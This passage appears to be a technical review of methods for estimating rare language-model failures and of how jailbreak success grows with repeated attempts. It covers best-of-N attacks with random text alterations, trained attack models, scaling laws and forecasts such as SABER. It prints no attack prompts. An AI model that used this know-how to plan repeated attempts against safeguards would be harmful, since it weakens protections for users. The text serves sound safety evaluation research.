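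Direct sampling can confirm these estimates only down to about one in 10,000. The comparison leaves out requests with no failures among the 10,000 direct samples, and the reference value is very uncertain for a request with only one or two. The paper also lists much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Checking that number directly would take hundreds of billions of answers. If the proposal's answers missed a kind of failure, the true probability could be far higher.

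The method needs the target's weights to create the altered version and token probabilities to calculate P(y | x). Most users of commercial models have neither. Long answers are also harder, because the importance weight is a product over all the tokens. If the target gives each token of a failing answer 5% less probability than the proposal does, the importance weight after 100 tokens is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. For a model that reasons before answering, the product also includes the reasoning tokens.

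Importance sampling helps less with showing that a model is safe. If none of the proposal's answers fail, the proposal may just be unlikely to produce the target's failures. An evaluator could guard against this by drawing each answer from the target or the proposal with equal probability. The combined failure rate is then at least p(x)/2, so n answers without a failure give a one-sided 95% upper limit on p(x) of about 6/n, twice the limit from n answers by the target alone.

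### Rewriting one answer many times

An evaluator can also reach rare outputs without building a second model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from physics that repeatedly rewrites an answer and favours versions with a higher score s(y), which might measure how hard the text is to read.

1. Cut the current answer at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
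2. If the new score is at least as high, keep the new version.
3. If the score has fallen by an amount Δ, keep the new version with probability exp(−λΔ), and otherwise return to the old one.
4. Repeat many times.

This is a Markov chain, because each version depends only on the one before it. After enough steps, answers of a fixed length appear with probabilities

P_λ(y | x) = exp(λ s(y)) P(y | x) / Z(λ),

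where Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger λ favours high scores more strongly. The model's own probabilities cancel out of the rule in step 3 because the model writes the new endings, so the evaluator needs only the text. The model does have to be able to continue from a partial answer.

The evaluator has to divide out the factor exp(λ s(y))/Z(λ) to recover probabilities under the original model, but Z(λ) is unknown. Dorman and colleagues run the chain at ten increasing strengths, add some direct samples and solve for all the Z values together. This works when neighbouring strengths produce overlapping scores, so that the samples cover the range from ordinary answers to extreme ones without gaps.

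They tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and measured how often it wrote text that was very hard to read. Each story continued the same opening for 100 tokens. They scored the stories with a standard readability index based on word and sentence length. Direct sampling and the Markov chain each used about 400 million tokens. The chain measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach, and its confidence intervals for rare scores were much narrower relative to the estimates.

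A Markov chain takes time to move away from its starting point, and stopping too early biases the result. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each run, along with any strength at which parallel chains still gave different results. They also compared full-length runs with runs half as long. For some of the rarest scores, the difference was nearly as large as the estimate, so those figures are probably reliable only to an order of magnitude.

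Many of the highest-scoring stories contained strings such as "Trurururu", which the index treats as one very long word, rather than difficult prose. The chain therefore measured how often the index is high, which isn't quite the same as how often the model writes like an academic.

The method also needs a score that rises gradually on the way to a failure. Readability rises this way, but a judge that labels every refusal 0 and every harmful answer 1 doesn't distinguish between refusals, so its scores can't guide the chain toward a harmful answer. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother measure that correlates with the failure, which an evaluator would have to design for each kind of failure.

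### Adding up harmful branches

All the estimates so far depend on chance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on p(x) that holds with certainty for a given judge and sampling setting. It treats the possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch is a partial answer.

1. Start with an empty answer, which has a probability of 1.
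2. Choose the most promising unfinished branch and compute the probabilities of its next token.
3. Create a new branch for each token that the sampling setting allows, which is the top 10 or top 20 in their tests.
4. Judge each new branch. If it is already harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.
5. After spending half the computing budget, extend promising branches with their likeliest tokens until they become harmful or reach the maximum length.

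Suppose a model begins an answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time, with "Sure" 8% of the time and with something else 2% of the time. Half the answers that begin with "Sure" continue with a word that makes them harmful. These harmful answers have a total probability of 0.08 × 0.5 = 4%, so p(x) is at least 4%, whatever the other answers contain.

Any partial search gives a valid lower bound for the same reason. The harmful branches don't overlap, because the search stops extending a branch once it is harmful, and unexplored branches can only add to the total. The search ranks branches by their probability and by how closely the model's internal state resembles its average state on examples of harmful answers. A poor ranking makes the bound lower than necessary, but still valid. The bound holds only if a harmful partial answer stays harmful however it continues, which isn't the case if the judge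 rates an answer harmless because it ends with a retraction.

The next table shows lower bounds for one harmful request to each of two models, with top-10 sampling. The judge was a list of three forbidden terms. Plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no failures in any of these cases.

| Temperature | Phi-4 | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
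| 0.6 | 8.4 × 10⁻²³ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.8 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

A bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ means at least one failure per 1.7 million answers on average, which could matter for a popular service. A bound of 10⁻³⁴ has no practical consequence by itself, though it proves that the failure is still possible under top-10 sampling. The comparison with plain sampling is also less impressive than it looks, because the sampling intervals are based on few answers. Their upper limits range from about 4% (95 answers) to 26% (12 answers).

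The lower bound can be far below the true value. In another test, with Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, 10% of the sampled answers were failures (95% interval 2.7% to 23.5%), but the tree search gave a lower bound of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. When failures are this common, a few dozen ordinary samples are much more informative than the tree search.

An upper bound is harder to get from the tree than a lower bound, because it has to account for everything the search left out. In the example above, p(x) could be as high as 100% until the evaluator examines the answers that begin with "Sorry". If all of those are harmless, p(x) is at most 10%. To prove this way that p(x) is below one in a million, the evaluator must find complete, harmless answers whose total probability exceeds 99.9999%. The answers must be complete because one that begins harmlessly can still turn harmful later.

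*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates both bounds. Its search always extends the most probable unfinished branch and checks complete answers with the judge. The gap between the bounds equals the total probability of the unresolved branches. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order needs fewer runs of the model to resolve every sequence with a probability above a chosen tolerance. But even a tiny tolerance can leave a wide gap, because a million unresolved branches with a probability of 10⁻⁷ each add up to 10%. In tests on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier with the same budget, though proving that a prompt is risky is easier than proving that it is safe.

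### Rare failures across many prompts

The chance can also lie in the prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use greedy decoding and estimate how often a randomly drawn prompt makes the model produce a particular next token t:

Pr[ M(x) = t ], with x drawn from a distribution D,

where M(x) is the token with the highest score. If producing t counts as a failure, every p(x) is 0 or 1 and this is the mean failure probability over the prompts. A value of 10⁻⁶ means that one prompt in a million always fails, whereas in the method of Angell and colleagues it means that one fixed prompt fails once in a million answers.

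Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and estimated their true values with about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and distribution. The rarest tokens occur only about four times in that many prompts, so their estimates are rough. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

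Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the prompt. One raises the probability of each prompt token according to how much it increases the score of t on average. The other uses a Markov chain that changes one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

Both methods must find a prompt that triggers the target token, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that turns its input into a cryptographic hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. Treating the codes as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of a given code, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

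Their alternative, activation extrapolation, works from the model's internal state just before it scores the tokens. It splits each sampled state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n states into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 samples become about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of artificial states that produce t. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so some artificial states may be combinations that no prompt would produce. In the tests, this method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

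That ranking depends on how the scoring treats errors. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero, for which the chosen error measure is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in a real application. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. It also introduces an estimator that works on internal states. When the two kinds of error were weighted about equally, this estimator did better than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because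 it tends to overestimate.

The new estimator uses multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues had already applied to image classifiers. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea using only prompts and responses. In its main test, a failure is a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the calculation went as follows.

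1. They ran 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. Starting from the prompts behind those responses, they made small random changes and kept only prompts that still passed 878 tokens. The longest 10% of responses in this new set had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the process from 1,719 tokens, and the next 10% mark was 8,118.
4. Among prompts that passed 8,118 tokens, 33.5% reached 20,000.

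The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.034%. It took 3,700 runs, and plain sampling with that many runs would have produced about one failure on average. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts, nearly always because hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average estimate fell within the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. Eshra and colleagues don't claim accuracy for probabilities much lower than those they could check this way. Like the Markov chain for readability, the method requires a graded score, and response length provides one.

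The random prompts are unlike anything a user would write. Each consists of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary, which a formula selects using random numbers. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Taking the vocabulary from a different model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates to expect in use.

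## Why does attack success grow with the number of attempts, and how fast?

Success at k, often written ASR@k for "attack success rate", is the share of requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It never falls as k grows, because later attempts can't undo an earlier success. How fast it rises depends on each attempt's chance of success and how much that chance varies across requests.

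### One request

Let p be the chance that a single attempt on a request succeeds. If the attacker sends the same prompt x every time, p is the failure probability p(x). If the attacker draws a fresh rewording for each attempt, p is the mean failure probability F(q). As with the repeated answers considered earlier, k independent attempts with the same p give

success at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The probability of at least one success approaches 1 exponentially, because each equal block of further attempts cuts the probability of no success by the same factor. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, that factor is about ten for every 229 attempts, so the probability of at least one success is about 90% after 229 attempts, 99% after 458 and 99.9% after 687.

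The formula doesn't describe an attacker who uses each reply to write a better prompt, since p then changes from one attempt to the next.

### Many requests

A set of test requests contains easy ones and hard ones. Success at k for the whole set is the average of the single-request formula,

success at k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ],

where E is the average over requests. The term E[(1 − p)ᵏ] is the remainder, the share of requests still expected to be unbroken after k attempts.

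Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 10% on half the requests and p = 0.1% on the other half. The average is 5.05%, and if every request had that probability, 100 attempts per request would succeed on 99.4% of them. With the mixture, 100 attempts succeed on nearly all the easy requests but fewer than a tenth of the hard ones, so the overall success rate is only 55%. It rises to 82% at 1,000 attempts.

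Any spread in p has this effect. By the earlier convexity argument for rewordings, the remainder is at least as large as it would be if every request had the average p. The slowdown can be large in real tests. For one attack on a Llama model, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports 49.9% success with one attempt and 95.0% with 100. If all the requests had been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 99.9%.

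### A worked case: the Beta distribution

To turn the average into a curve, one needs to know how p is spread across requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with density

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

The constant B(α, β) makes the total probability 1, and the mean is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more of the requests near p = 0.

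Multiplying this density by (1 − p)ᵏ only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1. The result is another Beta density without its constant, and its integral is B(α, β + k). The remainder is therefore

E[(1 − p)ᵏ] = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large k, the ratio Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k) approaches k^(−α), and so

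remainder ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

This is a power law. Ten times as many attempts always divide the remainder by 10^α, however many attempts came before.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The mean p is then 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The table compares success under this distribution with success when every request has p = 9.1%.

| Attempts per request | Success if every p is 9.1% (%) | Success if p follows Beta(0.4, 4) (%) |
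|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 61.4 | 40.7 |
| 100 | 99.99 | 73.6 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100 | 89.4 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100 | 95.8 |

The two cases are indistinguishable with one attempt per request, but after 100 attempts the Beta distribution leaves about 26% of requests unbroken and the other leaves fewer than one in 10,000. Under the Beta distribution, halving the share of unbroken requests eventually takes 5.7 times as many attempts.

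The growth slows because easy requests break early and leave increasingly hard ones, even though each request's p stays the same. After j failed attempts, the p of an unbroken request follows a Beta(α, β + j) distribution, and the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). For Beta(0.4, 4), that probability is 9.1% on the first attempt, 0.38% after 100 failed attempts and 0.04% after 1,000.

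### Where the exponent comes from

After k attempts, most requests with p well above 1/k have broken and most with p well below 1/k have not, so the share still unbroken should be close to the share with p below 1/k. Under Beta(0.4, 4), 12.0% of requests have p below 1 in 1,000, and 10.6% of requests remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Nearly nine-tenths of those unbroken requests have p below 1 in 1,000.

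This reasoning doesn't depend on the Beta distribution, only on how many requests lie close to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the general version. If the density of p behaves like C p^(b−1) near zero, then for large k

remainder ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The proof uses the fact that only values of p around 1/k or smaller matter when k is large. There, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), and substituting u = kp gives

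∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = Γ(b) k^(−b).

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law with exponent b implies a density of this shape near zero.

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the remainder is exactly 1/(k + 1), so about 1% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts. If p is instead spread evenly between 1% and 100%, no request has p below 1%, and the remainder shrinks exponentially. The theorem doesn't cover requests with p exactly zero, which truncated sampling makes possible. If 5% of requests have p = 0, attack success levels off at 95%.

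The same mathematics applies to repeated attempts at useful tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed existing results from Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems and from attacks on several chatbots with 159 harmful requests. In both cases, the success rate on each problem or request approached 1 exponentially as attempts increased, while the average across them usually followed a power law. On the mathematics problems, the fitted exponent rose from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest.

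### The power law in attack results

The attack results came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, who had noticed the power law without deriving it. They made up to 10,000 attempts on each request, with a fresh random alteration of the text each time, and people reviewed the outputs that the judge had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, failed on 0.6% of the requests when asked once without alterations. Success against it was 41% after 100 altered attempts and 78% after 10,000. For many models, the curves fitted

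−log(success at k) = a k^(−b).

The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while the value of a varied more. Schaeffer and colleagues list values of b for text attacks from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. Halving the left-hand side takes about 15 times as many attempts at the lower value and 4 times as many at the higher. Hughes and colleagues worked in batches of 60 and stopped on a request once an attempt had succeeded, so the attempts weren't strictly a fixed number of independent draws. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the correction for this minor.

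The formula also matches the mixture law closely only when success is near 1, as Feng and colleagues point out, because −log(1 − r) is close to r only when the remainder r = 1 − success is small. At 90% success, −log(success) is 0.105 and r is 0.100. At 50% they are 0.69 and 0.50, and at 10% they are 2.30 and 0.90. Success against Gemini 1.5 Pro was only about 50% after 10,000 attempts, so the two formulas differ over its whole curve.

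A straight line on Hughes and colleagues' plot can therefore be partly a coincidence. The next table gives the slopes for Beta(0.4, 4), whose true exponent is 0.4. Each slope is the exponent that a power law would need to match the change over one tenfold increase in attempts.

| Range of attempts | Slope of −log(success) | Slope of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
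| 100 to 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The slope of −log(success) hardly changes, so the plot looks like a power law from the first attempt. A line fitted to it gives an exponent somewhat above 0.4. The remainder follows a power law only from about 100 attempts onward. With other values of α and β, the plot of −log(success) can be visibly curved.

Hughes and colleagues also found that requests that take many attempts on one model tend to take many on others. They ranked requests by the number of attempts needed for the attack to succeed, and the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. Much of the variation in difficulty therefore comes from the requests themselves. A model with a defence called circuit breaking was an exception, and its rankings had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with those of other models.

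The random alterations also mattered. Over 500 attempts, altered versions succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeats of the unchanged request on the three text models compared. But altered prompts that had worked once worked only 15% to 46% of the time when resent at temperature 1, depending on the model. Success therefore depended on chance in both the wording of the prompt and the model's answer.

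Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, writes both kinds of luck into one formula. If an attacker draws N rewordings of each request and samples M answers to each rewording,

success = 1 − E[ ( E′[(1 − p(x′))ᴹ] )ᴺ ],

where E′ averages over the rewordings x′ of one request and E averages over requests. With M = 1, the inner average is 1 − F(q), which gives back the mixture formula.

One model in the attack data, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law, because its remainder fell faster than any power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack broke every request within the budget, so the model had no group of requests with p close to zero to slow the fall of the average.

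### When even the safest request can fail

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) covers both kinds of curve with one theorem. The probability of a safe answer is P = 1 − p, and the highest value it can approach on any request is P_max = e^(−μ). If μ = 0, some requests have P arbitrarily close to 1. If μ is above zero, every request gets an unsafe answer with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−μ), which is close to μ when μ is small.

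Their assumption concerns the safest requests only. As ε shrinks to zero, the share of requests with P ≥ P_max(1 − ε) must behave like c ε^ν, for some constants c and ν. A small ν means that many requests lie close to the safest possible value. For large k, the theorem then gives

remainder ≈ c Γ(ν + 1) e^(−μk) k^(−ν).

The remainder is E[Pᵏ], and dividing each P by P_max takes out the exponential factor P_maxᵏ = e^(−μk). The other factor, E[(P/P_max)ᵏ], averages the kth powers of numbers that can come arbitrarily close to 1, and it shrinks as a power law for the reason given above. When μ = 0, only the power law remains, and for a Beta distribution ν equals α.

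Suppose each attempt on every request in the Beta(0.4, 4) example has an additional, independent 0.1% chance of succeeding. This multiplies the remainder after k attempts by 0.999ᵏ. Success at 100 attempts rises only from 73.6% to 76.1%, but at 1,000 it rises from 89.4% to 96.1%, and at 10,000 from 95.8% to 99.9998%. The local exponent, which is the steepness of the remainder on a log-log plot, is about ν + μk, with ν = 0.4 from the power law and μ = 0.001 from the exponential part. The two terms are equal at k = 0.4/0.001 = 400, so a test that stops at 100 attempts would probably miss the exponential part.

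Halder and colleagues tested Llama and OLMo models with and without attack text added to the requests, using Mistral 7B as the judge. They plotted log(−log(success)) against log k, so that a power law gives a straight line and an exponential term bends it downwards. Success grew slowly and roughly as a power law without attack text, but adding it bent the curves downwards, as an exponential term would. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports qualitatively similar behaviour in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with two methods of generating attack text and two sets of requests.

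The outcome also depended on the model. Under attack, the line stayed nearly straight for a stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, and bent sharply for Llama 3.2 3B. Halder and colleagues conclude that an attack produces exponential growth only if it is strong relative to the model's safety training. But a straight line shows only that μk is small over the range tested. If every request had a minimum failure probability of one in a million, the curve wouldn't bend noticeably until the attempts numbered in the hundreds of thousands. The comparison therefore supports a much lower minimum for the stronger model, but doesn't establish that the minimum is zero.

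### What the spin-glass model adds

The theorem takes the distribution of P as given. Halder and colleagues also built a simplified model of text generation in which an attack can change μ from zero to a positive number. The model is based on ideas from spin glasses, physical systems whose many small magnets influence one another in random and conflicting ways.

An answer in this model is a string of N values, each +1 or −1, in place of tokens. The prompt determines a set of random weights Jₑ, one for each group e of a fixed number of positions. A string σ has the energy

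H(σ) = −Σ Jₑ × (product of the values in group e), summed over all groups,

and the model samples low-energy strings more often. At a low enough temperature, most of the probability collects in separate clusters of similar strings. Halder and colleagues label some of the most probable clusters unsafe. They represent attack text as a magnetic field that pulls the sampling towards the centres of those clusters, while the labels stay fixed.

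A weak field represents short attack text. The unsafe clusters still have almost no probability on some prompts, so μ = 0 and the remainder follows a power law. With a strong field, which represents long attack text, μ is positive because the unsafe clusters keep some probability on every prompt.

The spin-glass model offers a reason why a stronger attack might change the form of the curve as well as its height. But the curve depends only on how the failure probability P is distributed across requests, and many different mechanisms could produce the same distribution. The theorem therefore doesn't need the spin-glass model, and the agreement with measured curves doesn't show that real language models generate text this way.

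### The hardest request on a finite list

Without truncated sampling, the smallest p on any finite list of requests is above zero. If a list has n requests, the remainder is an average of n exponentials. Once the attack has broken nearly everything else, the hardest request dominates and the remainder becomes

(1 − p_min)ᵏ / n,

where p_min is that request's p. Every finite test therefore ends in exponential growth if it runs for long enough, whatever the model.

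Biroli argues that this accounts for the reported change from a power law to an exponential. The evidence comes from up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests. For the model Qwen 2.5 3B, the curve became exponential at about the number of attempts by which attacks on even the hardest request had usually succeeded. Biroli then repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests. Each subset's curve became exponential when the hardest request in the subset began to dominate the curve, which happened later for larger subsets. If the minimum failure probability were a property of the model, every subset would have had the same limiting rate.

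This result may not hold for the attacks that Halder and colleagues used, because Biroli's main tests added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. A smaller test with altered characters did support the same general model. Long attack text could still give every request a substantial p. An evaluator would have to show this by adding more requests to the list and finding that the limiting rate stays the same.

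Biroli also disputes the power law. In the Qwen 2.5 3B results, the local exponent of the remainder rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at between 100 and 1,000, without levelling off. A Beta distribution predicts that it settles at α. The results fit better if log p, instead of p, follows a bell curve across requests, which makes p log-normal. The share of requests with p below 1/k then shrinks faster than any power of k, and for large k the exponent keeps growing roughly as

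(log k − m) / σ²,

where −m is the mean of log p and σ is its standard deviation. On this account, a fitted power law describes only the range of attempts that someone happened to test.

The evidence for a log-normal spread comes from five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, tested mostly on one set of requests. Only two of the models had runs of 10,000 attempts. A Beta distribution also failed to fit the results of *Depth, Not Breadth*, in which attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests and only rarely for a long tail of others.

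### Growth that comes from the judge

Judge errors add up over repeated attempts and can also change the shape of the curve. If a judge wrongly labels a share ε of safe answers as failures, the measured p of each request is ε + (1 − ε)p. The measured remainder after k attempts is then the true remainder multiplied by (1 − ε)ᵏ, the same form of effect that a minimum failure probability has. With ε = 0.1%, the numbers match the earlier example, and measured success after 1,000 attempts would be 96.1% when the true figure is 89.4%. A curve that turns exponential may therefore reflect the judge's error rate rather than the model's behavior.

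Judges can have high error rates. When people checked a sample of Qwen 2.5 3B's answers for Biroli, they agreed with 14% of the main judge's harmful labels and 79% of a stricter judge's. Under the main judge, attacks succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts on each of the 400 requests, but under the stricter judge they never succeeded on five of them. The exponent drifted upwards under both judges, but the curve turned exponential at about 100 attempts under the main judge and beyond 10,000 under the stricter one.

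*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar gap for unchanged requests repeated many times. Success was 100% when the judge only looked for typical refusal phrases, 50% when a language model assessed the answers, and about 42% in an informal human review. Because the review still found many real successes, the paper suggests that some harmful answers are merely improbable and appear with enough sampling. It does not establish how many of the additional successes are incoherent answers that got past the judge.

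## Can success at large budgets be forecast from small tests?

Measuring success after 1,000 attempts on each of 159 requests takes 159,000 answers, and 100,000 attempts on each would take nearly 16 million, so researchers try to extrapolate from smaller tests. Feng and colleagues forecast the share of requests on a list that an attack will break if every request gets many attempts. This forecast applies best to an attacker who keeps retrying the same request. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk, the largest failure probability among many different queries, which applies best to a service that receives varied queries.

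### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Success on one attempt is a poor guide to success on many. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with a model trained to write attack text and, separately, with random changes to the characters of each request. The trained attacker did better on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained attacker on 75%.

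The data for a forecast are simple counts. An evaluator makes n attempts on each request and records Sᵢ, the number of successes on request i. The obvious forecast for a larger budget N treats Sᵢ/n as the request's true chance of success:

forecast = average over requests of 1 − (1 − Sᵢ/n)ᴺ.

This estimate tends to be too low, mainly because it assigns p = 0 to every request with no observed successes. A request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of producing none in 1,000.

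Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, instead estimates how p is spread across the whole list. It assumes the Beta distribution from the previous section. The chance of s successes in n attempts is then the usual binomial probability, averaged over that distribution:

Pr[ Sᵢ = s ] = C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to place s successes among n attempts. Multiplying these probabilities over all requests gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the α and β that make it largest. A request with no successes now counts as evidence that its p is low, without implying that it is zero.

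Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used this likelihood to forecast success on mathematics, programming and attack data. They also explain why it is risky to extend a straight line fitted to the early part of the success curve. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part can also reflect mostly the easy requests, while the later part depends on the hard ones. In their tests, extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

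SABER's main estimator combines the fitted α with the success rate measured at n. Under the power law, going from n to N attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by (n/N)^α, so

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator because it starts from a measured value. Suppose 100 attempts break 60% of requests and α is 0.3. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5, which lowers it from 40% to 20%. The forecast at 1,000 attempts is therefore that 80% of requests will be broken. The constant β cancels, and the measured starting point corrects for some of the mismatch between the Beta curve and the real data.

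Solving the same formula for N gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target. In this example, breaking 95% of requests takes 100 × (0.40/0.05)^(1/0.3), or about 102,000 attempts per request. The answer is very sensitive to α, rising to about 410,000 for α = 0.25 and falling to 38,000 for α = 0.35. In one place in their commentary, Feng and colleagues wrongly associate a small α with a small required budget. They checked three such forecasts for a 95% target, using 200 attempts per request. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

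### How accurate were the forecasts?

Feng and colleagues tested every combination of three attackers, two target models and two judges on 159 harmful requests. They made 10,000 attempts on each request to establish the true success rates, then used a random 100 of those attempts to forecast success at 1,000 attempts. Their method, SABER, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points over the twelve combinations, compared with 12.04 for the obvious forecast. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the twelve rows of the results table average 1.66. Another passage gives 1.8 and 9.4 for what appears to be the same comparison.

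The next table shows the six combinations in which GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. The last column is the p-value of a test of whether the Beta distribution fits the data. A low value indicates a poor fit.

| Attacker and target | True success at 1,000 (%) | Obvious forecast (%) | SABER (%) | Fit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2 | 58.9 | 70.0 | 0.290 |
| Trained attacker, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 0.007 |
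| Random characters, GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6 | 67.0 | 82.5 | 0.032 |
| Random characters, Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0 | 65.4 | 88.9 | 0.826 |
| Rewriting model, GPT-4.1-mini | 98.4 | 90.3 | 97.9 | 0.223 |
| Rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7 | 73.3 | 90.6 | 0.123 |

In five of the twelve combinations, true success at a budget of 1,000 was above 98%, so any forecast near 100% would have been accurate. In the other seven, SABER's average error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 17.2 for the obvious forecast.

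Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, and Feng and colleagues list this bias as an open problem. The anchored estimator keeps the exponent fixed at α for more attempts than the test used. If the exponent instead keeps rising with the number of attempts, as Biroli found for Qwen 2.5 3B, the unbroken share falls faster than the formula predicts, so the forecast is too low.

The Beta distribution passed the fit test in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits to borderline p-values or to too many requests on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. But the fit test is a weak guide to forecast accuracy. The two combinations that failed it had forecast errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points, while the marginal one had the largest error, 6.1 points. The test covers the whole spread of p, but success at 1,000 attempts depends mostly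 on the requests with the lowest p, and 100 attempts provide little information about those.

Testing more requests can help more than making more attempts on each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model to only 80 of the 159 real requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 requests it was 2.9. The method can also give a confidence interval, but the simple interval for the anchored estimator includes only the uncertainty in α and treats the measured success rate at n as exact.

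### Requests that never break

A Beta distribution gives no weight to p = 0 exactly, so its forecast always approaches 100% as the budget grows. Kazdan and colleagues describe a case where this forecast is wrong. Half the requests break with probability 30% on each attempt and the other half never break, so the true success rate levels off at 50%.

Suppose an evaluator makes 10 attempts on each of a large number of such requests. About 51% of them have no successes. The best-fitting Beta distribution has α ≈ 0.47 and β ≈ 2.8, and the anchored forecast at 1,000 attempts is

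1 − 0.51 × (10/1,000)^0.47 ≈ 94%.

The fit treats the unbreakable requests as hard ones that would break after enough attempts. With 100 attempts on each request, the forecast is still about 67%.

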